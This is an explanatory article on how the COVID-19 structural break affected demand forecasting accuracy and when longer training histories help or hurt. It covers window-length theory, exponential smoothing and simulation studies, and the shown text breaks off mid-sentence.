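# Demand forecasting after the COVID-19 break: lost accuracy and the value of longer training history

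## What changed in demand, and what a forecaster has to decide

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product or service people will want in a future period. Manufacturers use it to plan production, hospitals to set staffing, and power companies to schedule generation. Most methods start from a demand series, a record of the quantity sold or used in each past month, week or hour, and project its patterns into the future. In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many of those patterns within weeks, and forecasts built on earlier data became less accurate.

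More of that earlier data did not obviously help. Angam, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization*, forecast monthly vaccine sales for the drug company GSK. Models trained on data from 2010 to 2017 forecast sales for 2018 and 2019. Models trained on data from 2010 to 2019 forecast sales for 2020 and 2021, and on the whole they did worse, despite two more years of training data.

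The comparison cannot show that the longer history was useless or harmful, because the length of the history and the years to be forecast changed together. The two added years, 2018 and 2019, also held no information about the pandemic. Isolating the effect of the longer history would require forecasting 2020 and 2021 twice from the same starting date, once with the older years and once without them.

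### Origins, horizons and training windows

Suppose a wholesaler has monthly sales data for one product since January 2015, and at the end of December 2019 a planner wants a forecast for March 2020. December 2019 is the forecast origin, the last month whose data the forecast may use. The horizon is the time from the origin to the month being forecast, here three months. The training window is the stretch of past data the planner uses to fit the model.

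A planner who keeps all the data has an expanding window, which holds 60 months at the December 2019 origin and grows by one month each month. The planner could instead use a fixed-length window. At the same origin, a 24-month window, for example, starts in January 2018 and drops that month when the figures for January 2020 come in.

Suppose demand changes in March 2020 and stays changed. By December 2021, the expanding window holds 84 months of data, 62 from before the break and 22 from after it. The 24-month window holds the same 22 post-break months but only 2 pre-break months, so the planner's choice of window makes a large difference. In December 2019, that choice could not have helped in this way because no window contained any post-break data. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) likewise say that if an abrupt break lies in the unknown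 future, no model can allow for it, and even careful tests on past data will grossly understate the coming error.

### Why more data normally helps

When demand is stable, a longer training window reduces estimation error, the gap between an estimate and the true value. Suppose monthly sales vary around a constant mean with a standard deviation σ of 10 units. The variance of an average of n independent months is σ²/n, so an average of 24 months typically misses the true mean by about 2 units and an average of 96 months by about 1. Estimation error matters more for a model with a seasonal pattern, because a 24-month window contains only two Januaries for estimating typical January sales.

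All of this assumes that past and future months follow the same process. *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2024) notes that forecasting models usually rest on this assumption, and that an event such as COVID-19 can make it false, at least for a while. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example of the resulting error, using a series with 250 observations before a break in its mean and 250 after it. The average of the last 250 observations estimates the new mean, but the average of all 500 is about halfway between the old and new means, which adds a quarter of the squared difference between them to the squared error.

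With means of 100 and 130 on either side of the break and a standard deviation of 10, doubling the window from 250 recent observations to 500, half of them from before the break, adds a squared bias of 225 to the error of the estimated mean. It reduces the variance only from 0.4 to 0.2. The break in this example is large, with a shift size d (the change in mean divided by the standard deviation of the noise) of 3, and 250 recent observations are plenty for estimating a mean. The choice is much less clear for a planner with a small shift and five recent months.

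Forecasters face a milder form of the same choice when change is slow. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) tested several window lengths on monthly inflation. Accuracy improved strongly as the window grew from 60 to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months best balanced estimation error against gradual change. These results are for inflation rather than product demand, and they don't show that 120 months would be right after an abrupt break.

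### Four kinds of change

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey of the statistical methods, separates partial changes, in which only some of a model's coefficients change, from pure changes, in which all of them do. The distinction matters when choosing a training window. If a shop's average sales rise but its December peak stays the same size, old Decembers are still good evidence about the peak.

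A break in the mean alone is a level shift. Online shopping in Britain is a fair example. According to *Online sales take record share in February*, in *Shares* magazine, the internet's share of retail sales rose from 20% in February 2020 to 36.1% in February 2021, while many shops were closed. By February 2026 it was 28.2%, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026). About half of the rise has reversed, although some of the remaining gap may be growth that would have happened anyway. For an online retailer in 2021, both the pre-pandemic level and the current one were poor guides to where the series would settle.

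Other series kept roughly the same yearly total but changed in timing. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) is a winter infection that sends many infants to hospital and so drives demand for children's beds. *Epidemiology of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations in Poland* reports that admissions of children under five peaked in February in each of the five seasons before the pandemic. Admissions then fell from 10,418 in 2019/20 to 259 in 2020/21. The next season peaked in October and the one after that in December, each with about twice the pre-pandemic number of admissions, so in Poland the level of demand changed as well as the timing. In the United States, infant admissions were back at their earlier level in 2021–22, but *Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV) Hospitalization Seasonal Patterns and Economic Burden* found that 55.0% of them occurred outside the usual season, compared with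 9.3% in 2018–19 and 18.0% in 2022–23.

If a model expects a February peak and the peak comes in October, its forecast will be too low in October and too high in February. Dropping the older winters from the training data may not fix this. *Epidemiology of respiratory syncytial virus in a German hospital*, a ten-year record from one clinic, reports no RSV admissions between April 2020 and July 2021, then an autumn wave, and then seasons that again began in October or November. A forecaster who had discarded everything before 2020 would have lacked the relevant winters when the earlier pattern returned. Seasonal patterns can also be daily or weekly, and Dong, Wen and colleagues (2026) documented shifts in both for electricity use in New Zealand in *From Lockdowns to Red Lights*.

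An interruption is a disturbance after which a series largely returns to its earlier pattern. Short-term visitor arrivals to Australia are an example, though their return took more than six years. Australia closed its borders in March 2020, and Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar report that arrivals fell to 2,250 in April. They stayed close to zero until late 2021, and the borders officially reopened in February 2022. In the year to June 2026, arrivals reached 9.1 million, 3% below the 9.3 million of 2018–19, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) in *Overseas travel trends*. ABS's *Overseas Arrivals and Departures, Australia* (2026) shows a similar gap in the monthly figures, with 755,530 visitors in August 2026, 4.3% fewer than in August 2019.

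Whether a series has "returned" can also depend on how finely the forecaster divides it. Australians' total trips abroad are modestly above their pre-pandemic number, but ABS reports that over the same period trips to Japan rose by 105% and trips to the United States fell by 37%.

The variance of the Australian arrivals also changed. Month-to-month movements were far smaller in 2020 than before because there were so few visitors. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar modelled the logarithm of arrivals to steady the variance, since equal percentage changes become equal in size on a log scale. A planner who ignores a change in variance will misjudge the uncertainty around a forecast, even if the central forecast is good, and so plan the wrong amount of safety stock or spare capacity.

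These categories are much easier to apply afterwards than at the time. Weekly demand for prescription respiratory drugs in Greece fell when lockdowns and masks reduced infections. In *The Impact of Climatic Factors on Respiratory Pharmaceutical Demand*, Schisa and Farnè (2025) applied a statistical procedure to the whole series and dated one break to 6 April 2020 and another to 20 September 2021, the start and end of the emergency. A forecaster in the summer of 2020 had seen only the first break and could not tell from the sales data whether the drop would last. The forecaster still had to decide, because someone who expects demand to return can treat the disrupted months as missing, while someone who expects the new level to last wants a model that adapts to it quickly.

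### A worse model or a harder series

Forecast errors may be larger after a break because the model was trained on data that no longer reflects current demand, or because demand itself has become harder to forecast.

Suppose a grocer sells flour and party candles, each averaging 100 packs a month with a standard deviation of 10. After the break, flour averages 130 with the same standard deviation, while candles still average 100 but their standard deviation rises to about 32. If a planner keeps forecasting 100 for both, each forecast has a mean squared error of about 1,000. For flour, 900 of that comes from the outdated mean, and a forecast of 130 would remove it. For candles, 100 is still the best forecast, and only new information, such as advance notice of restrictions on gatherings, could reduce the error.

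Forecastability is the term for how small the error of the best available forecast can be, as distinct from the error of one particular model. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, gives the split an exact form for probability forecasts under logarithmic loss, a score that penalises a forecast according to how little probability it gave to what then happened:

$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid I)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{D(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{due to the model}}$$

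Here H(Y | I) is the uncertainty that remains about future demand Y given the available information I. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's distribution q is from the true distribution p, and is zero only when they match. Catt measures forecastability as the largest reduction in expected loss that any method could achieve over a baseline that ignores the information. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026), which develops the same split, concludes that a more complex model helps only where D(p‖q) is the larger of the two terms.

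An error figure alone is not enough to tell which term has grown. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026), a study of measurements from electricity grids, separates the intrinsic predictability of a series from the predictability that a given model achieves. A partial check is to run a very simple method over the same months, such as the naïve forecast, which repeats the last observation. If the elaborate model got worse and the naïve forecast did not, the problem is probably in the model. If both got worse, the evidence is weaker, since they may share a fault.

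### Three measures of error

Suppose actual sales in two months were 100 and 50, and the forecasts were 90 and 70. The errors are 10 and −20.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by actual sales, ignores the sign and takes the average. That gives 10% and 40%, so the MAPE is 25%. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) averages the squared errors: (100 + 400)/2 = 250. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) compares the errors with the normal movement of the series:

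$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSFE}}{\text{mean squared one-period change in the training data}}}$$

If sales in the training data rose or fell by 10 each month, the denominator is 100 and the RMSSE is √2.5, or about 1.58. The forecast errors were therefore about one and a half times the size of an ordinary monthly change.

Each measure can mislead after a break. MAPE grows when demand falls, even if the errors in units stay the same. A miss of 10 units is a 10% error when sales are 100 and a 20% error when sales are 50. When demand is near zero, the percentage becomes absurdly large. A forecast of 500,000 visitors to Australia for April 2020 would have had an error of about 22,000%. MSFE depends on the units, so large series dominate any average across products, and squaring the errors gives most of the weight to the few months with the largest ones.

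RMSSE avoids those problems but scales errors using the training data. If demand later becomes more volatile, the scale stays the same and the score rises, regardless of the model's quality. Changing the training window also changes the scale, so identical forecasts from two windows can receive different scores. This affects the vaccine comparison, which used one scale based on 2010 to 2017 and another based on 2010 to 2019. However, Angam and colleagues also found worse results on a measure of net over- or under-forecasting that does not use this scaling, so the scaling is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy.

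### What "after COVID" refers to

Published comparisons of accuracy "before and after COVID" cover very different periods, and many of the "after" periods fall inside the pandemic. For the vaccine sales, "after" means 2020 and 2021. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2023), a study of a British delivery platform, uses "post-Covid" for April 2020 to March 2021. In *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020), the "post-pandemic" data come from May 2020. Dong and colleagues start their post-COVID period in September 2022, once New Zealand had lifted its restrictions. *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* (Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues, 2023) divides data from four American emergency departments into the period before the pandemic, the 25 months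 of the pandemic, and the 14 months that followed.

Besides the dates, it matters whether a study retrained its models. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) uses 2022 as its "post-COVID" year, which is later than most. With only that one year of new data, the researchers applied their pre-pandemic models without retraining them. Their result measures how well the old models forecast the new demand, not how well models refitted in 2022 would have done.

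## Theory: when old data help and when they hurt

Suppose monthly demand for a product varies independently around a constant mean, with standard deviation σ. The break then shifts the mean permanently by d standard deviations. A planner forecasts next month's demand by averaging the last v1 months before the break and all v2 months since. In this simple case, we can calculate exactly how each extra month of old data changes the forecast error.

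### The error of an average

Call the old mean μ₁ and the new one μ₂. Old months make up a share v1/(v1+v2) of the window, so the average misses the new mean by that share of the shift. The average also contains some noise of its own, and next month's demand will contain fresh noise. The forecast error is therefore

$$e = \varepsilon_{\text{next}} - \bar{\varepsilon} + (\mu_2 - \mu_1)\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}$$

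where ε̄ is the average noise in the window. The two noise terms are independent and average zero, so the cross-products disappear when the error is squared and averaged. Dividing by σ² gives

$$\frac{\text{MSFE}}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{1}{v_1+v_2} + d^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2$$

Pesaran and Pick derive the same formula, in slightly different notation, in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (2010). The first term, 1, is next month's noise, which no choice of window can remove. The second term is estimation error, which falls with every month added to the window. The third is the squared bias, which grows with the share of old months and with the square of the shift.

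With no old months, the result is 1 + 1/v2. Adding v1 old months reduces the estimation error by v1/(v2(v1+v2)), so the longer window is better only if the squared bias is smaller than that. This simplifies to

$$d^2 < \frac{1}{v_1} + \frac{1}{v_2}$$

A planner can also keep some of the old months and drop the rest. The number that minimises the error is

$$v_1^* = \frac{v_2}{2v_2d^2 - 1}$$

If 2·v2·d² is 1 or less, each added old month lowers the error, so the planner should use all of them. These rules assume unlimited old data. For a record with only v1 old months, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) show in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* that the whole record is the best window when d² is less than (1/v1 + 1/v2)/2.

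### One year after a break

The table gives the MSFE, divided by the noise variance, for a planner with 12 months of post-break data. If σ is 10 units and mean demand was 100 before the break, d = 0.25 means a rise to 102.5 and d = 1 means a rise to 110.

| Shift size d | No old months | 24 old months | 96 old months | Best number of old months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.083 | 1.028 | 1.009 | all |
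| 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.056 | 1.059 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1.083 | 1.139 | 1.207 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 1.472 | 1.799 | 1 |

For the smallest shift, old data help, and keeping all 96 months is almost as good as keeping 24, the best number. For a shift of one standard deviation, using the full history raises the error by about two-thirds compared with using only the post-break months. Keeping one old month still improves the result, but by less than 0.001.

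With 96 months of old data, the planner should keep all of them if d is below about 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.31, dropping some is better, although using all of them is still better than using none. Above 0.31, using all of them is worse than using none.

The possible gain is also much smaller than the possible loss. Old data can reduce the error by at most the estimation error of the post-break average, 0.083 here, while their bias can add nearly d². A planner who cannot tell whether d is 0.25 or 1 risks far more by keeping 96 old months than by dropping them.

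Old data become less useful as post-break data accumulate. Three months after a shift of half a standard deviation, the post-break average has an MSFE of 1.333, and adding all 96 old months reduces it to 1.245. By twelve months, as the table shows, adding the same 96 months increases the MSFE. Even with a shift of only 0.25 standard deviations, adding them after three years raises it from 1.028 to 1.041. An expanding window can therefore be a sensible choice soon after a small break but a poor one later.

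### A break after training ends

If the break comes after the forecast origin, v2 is zero and every month in the window is an old one. The formula becomes

$$\frac{\text{MSFE}}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{1}{v_1} + d^2$$

With d = 1, extending the history from 96 to 120 months lowers the result from 2.010 to 2.008, and an infinitely long history would lower it only to 2. More data from before the break give a more precise estimate of the old mean, but demand after the break has a different mean.

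The GSK vaccine models had training periods of these two lengths. Real models estimate more than a single mean, so extra data reduce their error more. For example, if a model estimates a separate mean for each calendar month, 96 months provide eight Januaries and 120 months provide ten. With the same shift, its MSFE for a January falls from 2.125 to 2.100. This reduction is larger than for a single mean, but still small next to the 1.0 that the shift adds. If vaccine demand shifted after 2019, two more years of earlier sales could not have reduced the resulting error much.

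A longer record might also help if it contains earlier breaks. The formulas here assume that nothing changes between the forecast origin and the month being forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, make the same assumption and note that, without it, the best forecast would have to consider how the new parameters might be distributed. Past breaks are evidence about that distribution, so they could help a planner set a more realistic range around the forecast, though they would seldom reveal the date or direction of the next break.

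### From averages to regression models

Many demand models relate sales to other variables, such as price, temperature or the day of the week. Pesaran and Timmermann's general result covers a regression in which the coefficients, and possibly the noise variance, change once. For a training window that starts at month m, the error is

$$\text{MSFE}(m) = \sigma_2^2\,(1 + B_m + E_m)$$

where σ₂² is the noise variance after the break, B is the squared bias and E is the estimation error. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that moving the start of the window further back before the break never reduces B. It never increases E either, provided that the noise was no larger before the break than after it. If the old data were noisier, E can move in either direction.

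This leads to their first proposition, that the best share of pre-break data is higher if the coefficients change little, if the noise variance rises at the break, and if there are few post-break observations.

The averaging example shows why the variance matters. Pesaran and Pick extend their formula to a break in both the mean and the noise, with κ for the old standard deviation divided by the new one. The estimation error becomes

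$$\frac{\kappa^2 v_1 + v_2}{(v_1+v_2)^2}$$

and d is the shift divided by the new standard deviation. Take 12 new months, 24 old months and a d of 0.25. If the noise was the same before the break, the MSFE is 1.056, as in the table. If the old noise was half as large, it is 1.042. If the old noise was twice as large, it is 1.111, and the planner would do better to drop the old months and accept 1.083.

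Adding a small amount of noisy old data can also make forecasts worse, even when adding a large amount would improve them. Suppose the mean did not change but the old noise was twice as large. Adding one old month raises the MSFE from 1.083 to 1.095, because that month gets the same weight as each of the less noisy recent months. Adding 96 old months instead lowers it to 1.034, because their noise largely cancels out.

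For a product whose sales became erratic in 2020, the calmer pre-pandemic months were therefore relatively valuable. By 2023, if sales had settled down, the noisy old months were the ones from the pandemic.

In a regression, the size of the break also depends on the conditions at the time of the forecast. If the noise variance is constant and the explanatory variables behave similarly before and after the break, Pesaran and Timmermann's best share of old data is

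$$\frac{v_1^*}{v_1^* + v_2} = \frac{1}{2v_2R}$$

R measures how much the break changes the prediction for the current values of the explanatory variables, relative to how precisely the model can estimate that prediction. For a simple average, R equals d², and the result matches the earlier rule.

Suppose a power company models demand as a constant plus a response to cold, measured in degrees below 15°C, and only the response has changed. On a 15°C day the break has no effect on the prediction, so R is zero and the company should use all its data. On a freezing day the same break may be large enough to make most of the old data harmful.

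Their second proposition averages over the possible values of a single explanatory variable. With no change in the noise, and a normally distributed variable with mean zero and variance ω², the error is

$$\frac{\text{MSFE}}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{1}{v-2} + \frac{\omega^2(\beta_1-\beta_2)^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{v_1(v_1+2)}{v(v+2)}$$

where v = v1 + v2 and β₁ and β₂ are the old and new coefficients. The best number of old months is again larger when the break is small and recent. It is also larger when the explanatory variable moves little compared with the noise, since a change in its coefficient then has little effect on demand. The numbers are close to those for an average. If the typical effect of the changed coefficient is 0.25 standard deviations and there are 12 new months, the MSFE is 1.100 with no old months, 1.058 with 24 and 1.059 with 96.

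### The assumption about explanatory variables

These propositions require strictly exogenous regressors, meaning explanatory variables that are independent of the noise in every period, past and future. Temperature is a reasonable example, because a random jump in ice-cream sales does not change the weather. Last month's sales are not strictly exogenous, because they contain last month's noise. Neither is a price that a shop cuts after a month of poor sales, because the price then depends partly on that month's noise.

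The trade-off is less simple for the many forecasting models that use past sales. Their coefficient estimates are biased in short samples even without a break, so adding older data can reduce that bias while introducing bias from the break. Pesaran and Timmermann found in 2005 that, under certain conditions, adding pre-break data to such models reduces both the bias and the variance of the forecast error, according to Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*.

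Nocciola simulated two related series, one of which wanders while the other follows it, and varied the number of observations before and after a break. In one experiment, the average level rose and the link between the series weakened. With ten post-break observations, adding five old ones gave the worst forecasts. Accuracy improved as more were added. By 20 old observations it was better than with the post-break data alone, and it was best at the maximum of 100. A planner using such a model who stopped because a few old months made the forecasts worse could therefore miss a better, longer window. With 100 post-break observations, adding three old ones gave the best forecasts and adding 30 gave the worst.

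### Flexible models need more data

Machine-learning models can capture complicated relationships, but they usually need more data than a simple regression. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove an upper bound on the prediction error, beyond unavoidable noise, when the process keeps changing. The bound has three parts: the model's inability to represent the true relationship, the estimation error, and the largest difference between the data's current distribution and its distribution in any period of the training window.

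A more flexible model reduces the error from misspecification but increases the error from estimation. A longer window reduces the estimation error but may increase the error from changes in the relationship over time. In one example, the relationship drifts by an amount η each period. The window that minimises the error bound grows in proportion to η^(−1/2) for a linear model and η^(−3/5) for a flexible one. Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.0001 per period gives windows of 100 and about 250 periods. The flexible model is better only if the drift is slow enough relative to the curvature that the linear model misses.

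The bound is cruder than the formula for an average, because one unusual month counts as much as a year of them. But it suggests that planners should choose the model and the training window together. When Capponi and colleagues predicted the returns of 17 American industry portfolios, a linear model trained on 64 months beat a random forest trained on the full history in more than half of the industries during each of three recessions. Stock returns are much harder to predict than most product demand, so the effect may differ in size for demand forecasts.

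### When demand returns to its old level

After an interruption, the oldest data may be more useful than recent data. Pesaran and Timmermann make this point about series with two breaks. Early data become relevant again if the second break reverses the first, but less relevant if it continues in the same direction.

Suppose a hotel has 96 normal months, then 24 pandemic months in which demand is two standard deviations lower, then six months back at the old level. Averaging the last six months gives an MSFE of 1.167. A 30-month window, mostly pandemic months, gives 3.593. The full history gives 1.153, because the normal months dilute the abnormal ones. Leaving out the 24 pandemic months gives 1.010, the lowest of the four.

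This calculation assumes that the hotel knows demand has fully returned. If the new level differs from the old one by even half a standard deviation, leaving out the pandemic months gives an MSFE of about 1.23, which is worse than relying on the last six months.

### Models that already discount old data

A training window either includes an old month at full weight or leaves it out, but including old months at a lower weight is better. For a single shift in the mean, Pesaran and colleagues show that the best weighting gives every old month the same weight and every new month the same higher weight. With 96 old months, 12 new months and a d of 0.25, each new month should count seven times as much as an old one. The MSFE is then 1.039, compared with 1.056 for the best window.

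Their result can be rearranged to show how much the old data are worth. With the best weights, v1 old months reduce the error by as much as this number of additional new months:

$$\frac{v_1}{1 + v_1d^2}$$

When d is 0.25, 96 old months are worth 13.7 new ones and 120 are worth 14.1. No amount of old data is worth more than 1/d² new months, which is 16 months here and one month when d is 1. With these weights, extra history never hurts, but its value soon levels off. The weights depend on the date and size of the break, which a planner must usually estimate, and a poor estimate can cancel the gain from using old data.

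Exponential smoothing avoids that requirement by gradually reducing each observation's weight as it ages. In its simplest form, each month gets γ times the weight of the month after it, where γ is between 0 and 1. Given a long history, pre-break data get a share γ^v2 of the total weight, where v2 is the number of months since the break. With γ = 0.9, that share is 28% after 12 months and 2% after 36.

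Twelve months after a shift of one standard deviation, this method has an MSFE of 1.132, compared with 1.799 for the plain average of all 108 months. Data more than 96 months old get less than 0.01% of the weight, so extending the window to 120 months barely changes the estimated level.

In stable times, the method never averages over enough months to remove the estimation error. With γ = 0.9, its MSFE stays at 1.053 however long the history, while that of a plain average approaches 1. The method is close to ideal when the mean drifts a little every month. Pesaran and colleagues' formula gives a best γ of about 0.905 if the typical monthly movement in the mean is a tenth of the noise standard deviation.

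Window length can still affect forecasts indirectly, because forecasting software usually estimates γ from the training data. A long, stable history favours an estimate near 1, which slows the response to a later break.

In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of discounting on simulated monthly series. They made two copies of each series, added a level shift of three standard deviations to one, and forecast the last 18 months of both. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average absolute error by a typical error of a naïve forecast. Without a shift, an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model had a MASE of 0.807.

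A shift one month before the forecast origin added 1.44 to that score. A shift six months before the origin added 0.15, and one 36 or 72 months before it added only 0.07, although the model was still fitted to the whole history. A shift six months after the origin added 1.28, so discounting did not protect against a break that was not yet in the data.

The same test included a seasonal naïve forecast, which repeats the value from a year earlier, and a neural network that used only the last 18 months as input. A shift six months before the origin added 1.14 to the error of the seasonal naïve forecast and 1.39 to that of the neural network. A shift 36 months before the origin added almost nothing to either. Sprangers and colleagues attribute these differences to how each method uses its history. Starting the training data earlier could change the network's fitted parameters, but its forecasts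 would still use only the last 18 months as input.

Differenced models forecast the change from the last observation, so they need no estimate of the long-run mean. The simplest is the naïve forecast, which is equivalent to a one-month window. It is unbiased one month after a permanent shift, but it copies all the noise in the last observation, so its MSFE in the averaging example is 2. Twelve months after a break, it beats the 108-month average only if the shift is larger than about 1.12 standard deviations.

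An autoregressive model falls in between. It predicts that demand will close part of the gap between its latest value and its estimated mean. Suppose demand has settled at a new level and the model still uses the old mean. If it predicts that 95% of any gap will remain after one month, its forecast for next month is wrong by 5% of the shift, and its forecast for 12 months ahead is wrong by 46% of the shift. Old data therefore distort such models' forecasts less at short horizons than at long ones.

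Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, explain how this can happen by accident. If a model ignores a shift in the mean, the estimated share of the gap that remains tends to move towards 100%, so the fitted model behaves more like a differenced one.

A simple autoregressive model fitted to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020 matched the lockdown period very badly, but it forecast well one month ahead from January 2021 to June 2022. A version with seven extra variables to mark the lockdown swings fitted much better but forecast much worse. How well a model fitted the disrupted months was therefore a poor guide to how well it would forecast afterwards.

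### When only part of the pattern changes

In the averaging example, the mean is the only thing to estimate, so a break in it makes all the old data misleading. After a partial break, a planner can let the level change while using the whole history to estimate the seasonal and weather effects that stayed the same. The usual way to do this is to add a step variable, which takes one value before the break and another after it.

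Suppose a shop has eight years of monthly sales from before a level shift and one year from after it, and its seasonal pattern has not changed. The shop wants to forecast next December. If it uses only the post-break year, its forecast is based on a single December and has an MSFE of 2. Averaging all nine Decembers without allowing for the shift gives an MSFE of 1.901 if d is 1 and 8.222 if d is 3.

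With a step variable, the shop estimates the new level from the 12 new months and the December effect from all nine years. The MSFE is

$$1 + \frac{1}{12} + \frac{11/12}{9} \approx 1.185$$

The size of the shift does not appear in this formula because the step variable removes the bias. Longer history lowers the MSFE, which would be 1.389 with two old years instead of eight, and 1.167 with ten. To use the step variable, the shop must know when the break occurred and have some post-break data to estimate the new level. The step variable does not help if the shift comes after the forecast origin.

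The method also depends on the rest of the model staying the same. Castle and colleagues distinguish a direct shift in the mean from one caused by a change in how strongly demand depends on its own past. A step variable can correct a direct shift. When the dependence changes, they also multiply the step variable by the previous observation, so the model can estimate both the old and new dependence.

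The same applies to seasonal effects. Suppose a shop's overall sales have doubled and its December sales are still 20% above average. The December peak has then doubled in units, so the shop should model it as a percentage. If a seasonal peak has moved to another month, as it did for RSV admissions in Poland, a step variable corrects the average level but leaves the forecast peak in the wrong month.

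## Simulations: choosing a window when the break is uncertain

In the averaging example, the best number of old months depends on the date of the break and on the shift size d. A planner usually has to estimate both, and the estimates are least accurate soon after the break.

Suppose the planner estimates the shift by subtracting the average of 96 old months from the average of 12 new ones. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the estimate has a standard error of

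$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{v_1}+\frac{1}{v_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{96}+\frac{1}{12}} \approx 0.31$$

This is also the largest shift at which using all the old months beats using none. The full history therefore helps only when the shift is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. A planner who estimates d at 0.3 could easily be facing a true shift of 0 or 0.6. Adding all 96 old months lowers the MSFE from 1.083 to 1.009 if the true shift is 0, but raises it to 1.294 if the shift is 0.6. The estimate is even less precise three months after the break, when its standard error is 0.59.

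The date of the break is also hard to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations and dated the breaks with the Bai–Perron procedure, a standard method. The average estimate was 62 for a large break after observation 75, and 16 for a smaller break after observation 25. In both cases, a window meant to hold only data from after the break often included earlier data too.

Procedures that date a break also need enough observations on each side of it. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, search for a break only in the middle 70% of the sample, which is a common choice. With monthly data from January 2015, that search could not have found a break in March 2020 until January 2021. The pandemic was unusual because forecasters knew its starting date from the news. They still had to estimate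 the size of the shift, and later the date of any recovery.

### The rules as procedures

Suppose a planner has 100 months of data and suspects a break.

To use post-break data only, the planner tests for breaks, estimates the date of the latest one, and fits the model to the months since then. If the test detects no break, the planner uses all 100 months.

For the estimated trade-off, the planner fits the model separately to the months before and after the same date, puts the estimated change and noise variances into the error formula, and picks the number of old months that gives the lowest predicted error.

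Cross-validation doesn't require the planner to know the break date. The planner sets aside the last 25 months as a test period. For each possible starting month, the planner forecasts every test month using only data from that start through the month before the one being forecast. The start with the lowest average squared error becomes the start of the training window. If the model needs at least 10 months of data before the test period, the window can start no later than month 65. With a break 25 months ago, cross-validation would keep at least ten months from before the break, and often more.

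Averaging forecasts from different training windows avoids choosing a single start date. The planner makes one forecast from a short recent window, another from a slightly longer one, and so on up to the full history, then averages the forecasts. Recent months appear in every window and the oldest month in only one, so older data get less weight. Pesaran and Pick give every forecast equal weight. Pesaran and Timmermann also tried giving more weight to windows whose recent forecasts had been accurate.

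Exponential weights need no break date either, but the planner must choose the rate of decay, γ.

The rule of Inoue and colleagues is for models whose coefficients change gradually. The planner first tests whether the coefficients are constant and uses all the data if the test does not reject this. Otherwise, the planner picks an initial window by cross-validation and estimates the coefficients' current values with a regression that lets them change linearly over time. The planner then fits the ordinary model to many windows and keeps the window whose forecast is closest to the one based on those estimated values.

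### Large breaks and small ones

Pesaran and Timmermann tested most of these rules on a simulated series that depended on its own previous value and the previous value of another variable, x. They ran each experiment 5,000 times. The table gives each rule's MSFE for 100 observations, divided by the MSFE from using the full history, so a number below 1 means the rule did better than the full history.

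| Change at the break | Observations since the break | Post-break data, estimated date | Cross-validation | Equal average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Effect of x rises from 1 to 1.5 | 75 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.931 |
| Effect of x rises from 1 to 1.5 | 25 | 0.863 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
| Effect of x rises from 1 to 2 | 75 | 0.719 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| Effect of x rises from 1 to 2 | 25 | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
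| Standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 4 | 25 | 1.207 | 1.030 | 1.038 |

Averaging did better than the other two rules for the smaller change. For the larger change, the three rules performed about the same if the break was distant, but using only post-break data did much better if the break was recent. A large break is easier to date, and each pre-break observation left in the window does more harm.

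Much of the difficulty with the smaller, recent break came from estimating its date. Using post-break data gave a ratio of 0.863 with the estimated date, but would have given 0.750 with the true date, which is better than averaging. With 200 observations and a large break 50 observations ago, estimating the date raised the ratio only slightly, from 0.314 to 0.319.

The estimated trade-off, which follows the theory most closely, was usually slightly worse than dropping the old data. After the large, recent break, its ratio was 0.429. Even with the true break date, its ratio was 0.395, compared with 0.369 for post-break data alone, because the rule still had to estimate the size of the change.

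When only the noise changed, the full history was best, and using only post-break data raised the MSFE by 21%. A run of unusually noisy observations can look like a change in the coefficients and lead the forecaster to discard good data. A planner could make the same mistake with a product whose sales have become erratic but whose average has not changed.

Pesaran and Timmermann also simulated series with two breaks. In the shorter samples, when the series' dependence on its own past changed, the best rule was either cross-validation or averaging without an estimated date, whether the second break reversed the first or continued in the same direction. When the effect of x changed, post-break data were best.

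### Averaging after a level shift

The breaks in those experiments changed the model's coefficients but left the long-run mean alone. Pesaran and Pick instead studied a shift in the mean, for which they could calculate the error of an average over windows exactly. Applied to the planner with 96 old months and 12 new ones, who averages over every window from the last 12 months to all 108, their formula gives

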